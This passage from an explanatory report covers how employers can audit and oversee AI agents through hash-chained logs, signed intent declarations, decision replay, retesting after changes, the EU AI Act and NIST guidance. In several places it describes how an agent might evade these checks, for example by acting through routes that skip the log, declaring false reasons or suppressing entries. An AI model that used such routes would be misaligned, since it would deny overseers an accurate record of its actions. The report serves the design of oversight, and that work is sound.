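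McCann argues that the auditor therefore does not have to trust the system that produced the ledger, but this is true only if the auditor has something independent to compare it with. Someone who controls the whole ledger could change record 17, recompute every later hash and present a consistent chain, or remove the most recent records. The employer can guard against this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party.

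Even an unaltered log can be incomplete or wrong. The hashes will still match if the assistant buys a ticket by a route that does not write to the log, or if the software records a false statement.

### Signed records

A digital signature links a record to a cryptographic key. It shows that something with access to the key signed this exact record, but not that the record is true or that a person read it.

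The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warns that when an AI agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. Its members report that some insurance companies have AI agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If the travel assistant uses the traveller's account, a log entry under her name is weak evidence that she bought the ticket. The assistant needs its own identity, and the log should link that identity to the person who delegated the task.

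*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a signed record of the agent's reasons. Before each action, the agent declares its goal, the basis for its decision and its confidence. A separate enforcement component signs the declaration and logs it before evaluating the request. After the action, the component compares what the agent asked to do with what it did.

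The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. On 10 June 2026, Sato submitted this version of the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. This version expires on 10 December, and the task force's rules allow citing it only as work in progress.

Signing the declaration in advance prevents the agent from inventing a different reason after something goes wrong. But Sato acknowledges that a compromised agent can declare a false reason from the start. The comparison after the action covers only the type of action. If the agent declares "buy ticket" and buys the wrong ticket, the comparison finds a match, so another check has to compare the details.

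How hard it is to suppress a log entry depends on where the enforcement component runs. Sato defines three levels. At the lowest level, the component is a library inside the agent's own environment, and outside registration of the logs is the main way to detect missing entries. At the middle level, a separate process holds the signing key where the agent cannot reach it. The highest level puts the component in a protected hardware environment. None of these levels ensures that the reason recorded in an entry is true.

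A declaration with a genuine signature can also be used in the wrong session. If, on Friday, a system accepts a declaration from Monday's booking session, the signature will be valid even though the circumstances have changed. Sato therefore requires the enforcement component to check that the declaration belongs to the current session.

### Replaying decisions

With a complete record, an auditor can rerun the policy check and see whether it produces the same decision. The record must include the original proposal, the policy version and all the other facts the check used. If the software looked up a fare at 10:07, the auditor needs that fare, because the current one may lead to a different decision.

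Replay can also help an employer assess a new rule. McCann simulated 200 refund requests, which led an agent to propose 847 actions. The software allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. When McCann replayed the proposals with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, the software allowed 89 of the 312 actions it had previously denied.

This count of changed decisions is reliable if the recorded facts are complete. It does not predict everything that would have happened under the new limit, because an agent whose refund goes through may take different steps afterwards. It also does not show whether those 89 refunds were justified. An auditor who gets the original answer again has confirmed only that the software was consistent, because both answers may rest on the same false e-mail.

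### When a result no longer applies

Evidence from testing an agent may not hold for a different model or set of tasks. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to recordings of 22 models without added defences. The rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, they flagged 97.4% in the banking tasks but only 16.5% in the travel tasks, where agents use different tools and face different attacks. An employer that relied on the banking result would badly overestimate how well the same rules protect a travel assistant.

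Reviewers change too, and approval fatigue can make them less careful within a single session. The table lists the main tests an employer should repeat after a change.

| Change | What to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Routes around the check; reviewers | It may find other routes, make different errors or explain them more persuasively |
| New or updated tool | Routes around the check; approval screen; log | It may add an action or a detail that the old software does not recognise |
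| New approval screen | Match between screen and purchase; reviewers | It may hide or emphasise different details |
| New reviewers or a heavier workload | Reviewers | They may know less or have less time |
| New policy | Whether the written rules match what the employer wants | A proof about the checking software may still hold, but the rules are different |

A proof can still hold after some of these changes. McCann's theorems do not depend on which model writes the proposals, and they cover any policy whose rules always finish. The result of a planted-error test stops being valid much sooner, because it measures particular people reviewing particular errors under particular conditions. If the supplier can replace the assistant's model without notice, the employer may not know that its last test is out of date.

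### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

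These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they will apply from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. An ordinary travel assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

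The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have some evidence that human oversight works, but it does not explicitly require them to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Under Article 9, providers must test that a system meets the Act's requirements, which include human oversight, and their technical documentation must assess the oversight measures. Article 14 does not prescribe a test or a maximum miss rate. A provider could therefore test the stop button thoroughly and still know little about whether anyone would press it in time.

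More specific requirements may come from technical standards. FEDIL gives the need to finish these as one reason for the postponement.

### What NIST has published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far concentrated on agents' identities and permissions. In February 2026, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues for a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. In a later blog post, NIST wrote that organisations can already issue credentials limited to a narrow purpose and a particular recipient.

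NIST also warned against relying on approval prompts in August 2026, saying that approval fatigue can weaken accountability, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* in the Japanese trade publication @IT. NIST mentioned a "flight plan" as one alternative, in which a person approves the range of permitted actions beforehand.

NIST published ten principles on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes rise, and agents should not be able to alter the record of their actions.

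These principles would help an employer control what the assistant can do and find out later what it did. They are non-binding guidance for designers, and the summary includes no requirement to measure whether reviewers recognise bad actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate possible solutions in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example systems.
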